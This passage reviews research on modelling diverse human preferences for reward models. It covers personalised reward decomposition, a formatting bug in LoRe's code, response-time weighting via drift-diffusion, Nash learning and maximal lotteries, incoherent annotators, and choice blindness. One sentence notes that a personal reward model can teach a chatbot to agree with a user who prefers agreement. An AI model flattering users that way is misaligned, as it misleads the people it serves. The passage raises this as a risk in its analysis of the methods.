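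In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal departure from it, then tested how much the personal part contributes. They fitted the model to a median of 225 comparisons from each of 200 users in Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries. The model correctly predicted about 67 per cent of new votes, three percentage points more than the pretrained reward model it started from. Setting every personal departure to zero changed this accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. For new users, adapting to five votes made predictions about 1.2 points less accurate than ignoring those votes. The personal part brought no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

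The method can find personal differences when they are large. On artificial users with tastes chosen by the researchers, the personal model predicted 91 per cent of votes, while a shared model predicted 52 per cent. When the researchers added opposing preferences for two groups to PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The null results may therefore mean that real differences between users are small, that people's votes are too erratic to reveal them, or that the pretrained model's description of each response leaves out the features people disagree about. Eldagla and colleagues accept that their tests can't exclude weaker or differently encoded preferences.

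They also found an error behind some earlier successes. The public code for LoRe, a well-known method of this kind, formatted each winning answer as plain text and each losing answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the winner by its punctuation. Correcting the format reduced accuracy from about 98 to 59 per cent, which is no better than the pretrained reward model.

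### Using response times

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, try to avoid fitting a new model for each person by training a transformer on many people's votes to predict a newcomer's next vote from a few earlier ones. In the simplified version they analyse, the transformer codes each vote as +1 or −1, multiplies it by the difference between the two responses' features, averages the results, and applies a fixed linear formula to this average. The average changes less and less as a preference gets stronger. Someone who picks one response 99 per cent of the time produces almost the same average as someone who always picks it, and no fixed linear formula can correct this for everyone.

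Their conclusion that adapting to new people from votes alone is "fundamentally impossible" is too strong, because their theorem covers only this simplified transformer. If a person's score is a weighted sum of known features, as they assume, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to enough of that person's votes on varied responses will recover the weights.

Their solution is still useful when votes are scarce. It relies on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain how long decisions take. Evidence builds up at an average rate v, the difference in utility between y and z, with random noise on top. The person chooses y when the total reaches b and z when it reaches −b. The chance of choosing y is then

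1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score gap of 2bv. Stronger preferences also lead to faster decisions. If a vote for y counts as +1 and a vote for z as −1, a person's average vote divided by their average response time is v/b. This ratio keeps growing with the strength of the preference, even when nearly all the votes already go one way.

In simulations with people unlike those in the training data, adding response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69.4 to 87.5 per cent. In a real experiment where 42 people chose between foods, accuracy rose from 63.1 to 70.5 per cent for people the model had not seen, given 16 of their choices. But in the simulations, response times made predictions slightly worse for people like those in the training data. The theory also averages response times across many people who share the same reward, which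 is impossible with a single newcomer.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to improve the pooled average instead. Their method works without knowing who cast each vote, even if each person votes only once. In the earlier pool of 80 per cent mild supporters of y and 20 per cent strong supporters of z, y won 60 per cent of the votes although z had the higher average score. With b set to 1, the mild supporters of y take 0.91 units of time on average and the strong supporters of z take 0.29. The method gives each vote a weight that depends on its speed: about 2.33 for a vote cast after 0.3 units and about 0.22 for one cast after 0.9. The weighted votes average out to the true average of v, which here favours z.

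They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared each pooled estimate with the average of separate fits to each person, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. The usual method levelled off at about 0.993 and theirs reached 0.998. Both scores are high, but their method reduced the error in direction from about 6.5 degrees to about 3.6.

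The method assumes that everyone has the same b, so a cautious person will appear to have weak preferences. Choosing between two long answers also takes much more reading than choosing between two sums of money, and a slow reader may hold strong views. A bigger worry is that an annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either will respond fast, and the formula will treat this habit as a strong preference. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, so nobody can check how often this would happen.

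### Replacing the score with a lottery

All the methods so far produce scores, and a score always implies a ranking. Nash learning from human feedback drops the score and aims for a model that no alternative can beat in more than half of votes. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents it as a game in which two players each propose a response and try to win the annotators' votes. Without a limit on drift, the result is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that chooses a set of probabilities instead of a single winner. Halpern and colleagues note that there is usually only one such set unless some votes are tied.

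For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the lottery gives pizza, curry and soup a one-third chance each. The chances are unequal when the majorities in the cycle differ in size. Suppose a beats b with 80 per cent of votes, b beats c with 60 per cent, and c beats a with 60 per cent. The lottery then picks a and b 20 per cent of the time each and c 60 per cent. Against a, for example, the lottery loses by a wide margin when it picks b and wins by a smaller margin when it picks c, but it picks c three times as often, so the wins and losses balance exactly. The Borda rule would choose a, which has the most votes across all the pairwise comparisons.

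The lottery is random only when there is a cycle or a tie. In the earlier pool, split 55 to 45 per cent, it always picks A, the majority's favourite, while the Borda rule picks B. Nash learning can therefore give a narrow majority everything, although its result no longer depends on which comparisons the developer collects. The best numerical support for Nash learning is still the worst-case bound of Gölz and colleagues.

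*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that indifferent annotators don't affect the result if they choose at random. Suppose 30 per cent of annotators prefer response y, 20 per cent prefer z and the rest toss a coin. Then y gets 55 per cent and z gets 45, so y leads by 10 points, as it would if the indifferent half hadn't voted. The maximal lottery depends only on these leads. The result no longer holds if the indifferent annotators share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer.

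### People without a stable ranking

Most of these methods treat a person as a fixed set of scores plus random error. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), for example, explicitly assumes that each kind of user has fixed weights on several qualities and a fixed "temperature", which sets how strongly differences in reward affect their votes. Methods that make this assumption can separate people who disagree, but they can't do much for someone who has no fixed scores.

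An annotator may always prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. The best personal Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts that she will choose at random, although she never hesitates. In Sun and colleagues' transformer, her three votes contribute (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a), which is zero, so the summary contains nothing about her. Response times would show that her preferences are strong, but they would cancel out too.

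Methods that use anonymous votes don't assume that individuals are coherent, but they can't detect incoherence. The earlier pool in which 71 per cent of annotators had cyclic preferences produced the same votes as a pool of annotators with rankings, so distributional preference learning and Nash learning would give the same results for both. If every annotator has a ranking, the Nash learning lottery never picks a response that they all rank below another. But in the earlier pool where every annotator had the same cyclic preferences over four responses, the lottery picks b a third of the time, although every annotator prefers a to b.

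People often lack settled opinions, even though cyclic preferences may be rare. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a personal reward model is only useful if the person has a stable preference to learn. Gârbacea replies that instability calls for better modelling. Some preferences, such as those about style, are fairly stable, and others vary with urgency or mood, so a model could learn what they depend on. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree, saying that training on a weak preference can be reasonable if someone chooses an answer in 75 per cent of contexts. But a better model doesn't help when the person has no opinion, or when the votes depend on the wording of the question or the order of the answers. A personal model trained on only a few such votes will fit noise. Eldagla and colleagues give this as the reason that adapting to five votes made predictions worse.

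Stable errors are more dangerous because a personal model learns them well. A user who consistently prefers answers that agree with him will get a chatbot that agrees with him. In a pooled reward, other people's votes might have reduced this effect.

### Asking for more than a vote

Asking people the same question twice helps show how accurately a model could predict their answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared two answers that used a chatbot's memory differently. When they repeated 75 comparisons in a later session, they favoured the same answer 68 per cent of the time. If the two votes are independent and a person has a chance q of favouring one answer, the votes agree with a chance of q² + (1 − q)², which is 68 per cent when q is 80 per cent. So even a perfect model of each person could predict at most about 80 per cent of such votes.

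People who had first called an answer "much better" chose it again 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 58.6 per cent for "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their models only on the stronger preferences. This is a sensible use of repeated questions, although with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest also varying the wording of questions and the order of answers, then excluding or giving less weight to people who seem to have no opinion. They think repeating even a small share of the questions would be informative, but it is not yet known whether this would produce a better reward model.

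Abstention helps in principle, but Saravanan and colleagues tested it only in simulations. Chua and colleagues let their Malaysian participants accept several answers to a question or none. A majority accepted the answer labelled C on 73 of the 107 questions, but if only one answer could win each question, C would have won 14, compared with 57 for A and 36 for B. Like the earlier figure of 79 per cent, these counts are close to what random acceptance would produce if the researchers broke ties in alphabetical order, so they may not show that choosing a single winner hides a lot of support for C.

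The participants also wrote a short reason for each decision, which gives better evidence than the decision alone. A reason can show that people who accept different dates for Malaysia's independence are thinking of different events, which no number of extra votes would reveal. But people don't always explain their own choices accurately. In experiments on "choice blindness" that began in 2005, researchers secretly swapped the photograph a person had chosen for the one they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen the photograph they had in fact rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators of chatbot answers also fail to notice when someone swaps their preferences.

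The paper recommends asking annotators how confident they are, checking their choices for consistency, and having them deliberate and commit to explicit criteria before they choose. Its three experiments demonstrate the problem but don't test these solutions. A fair test of deliberation would compare annotators who had set out their criteria with others who had not, and ask both groups to judge the same answers again some weeks later. It would also need pairs in which one answer is known to be better, since people who commit to a bad criterion may become more consistent in their mistakes.
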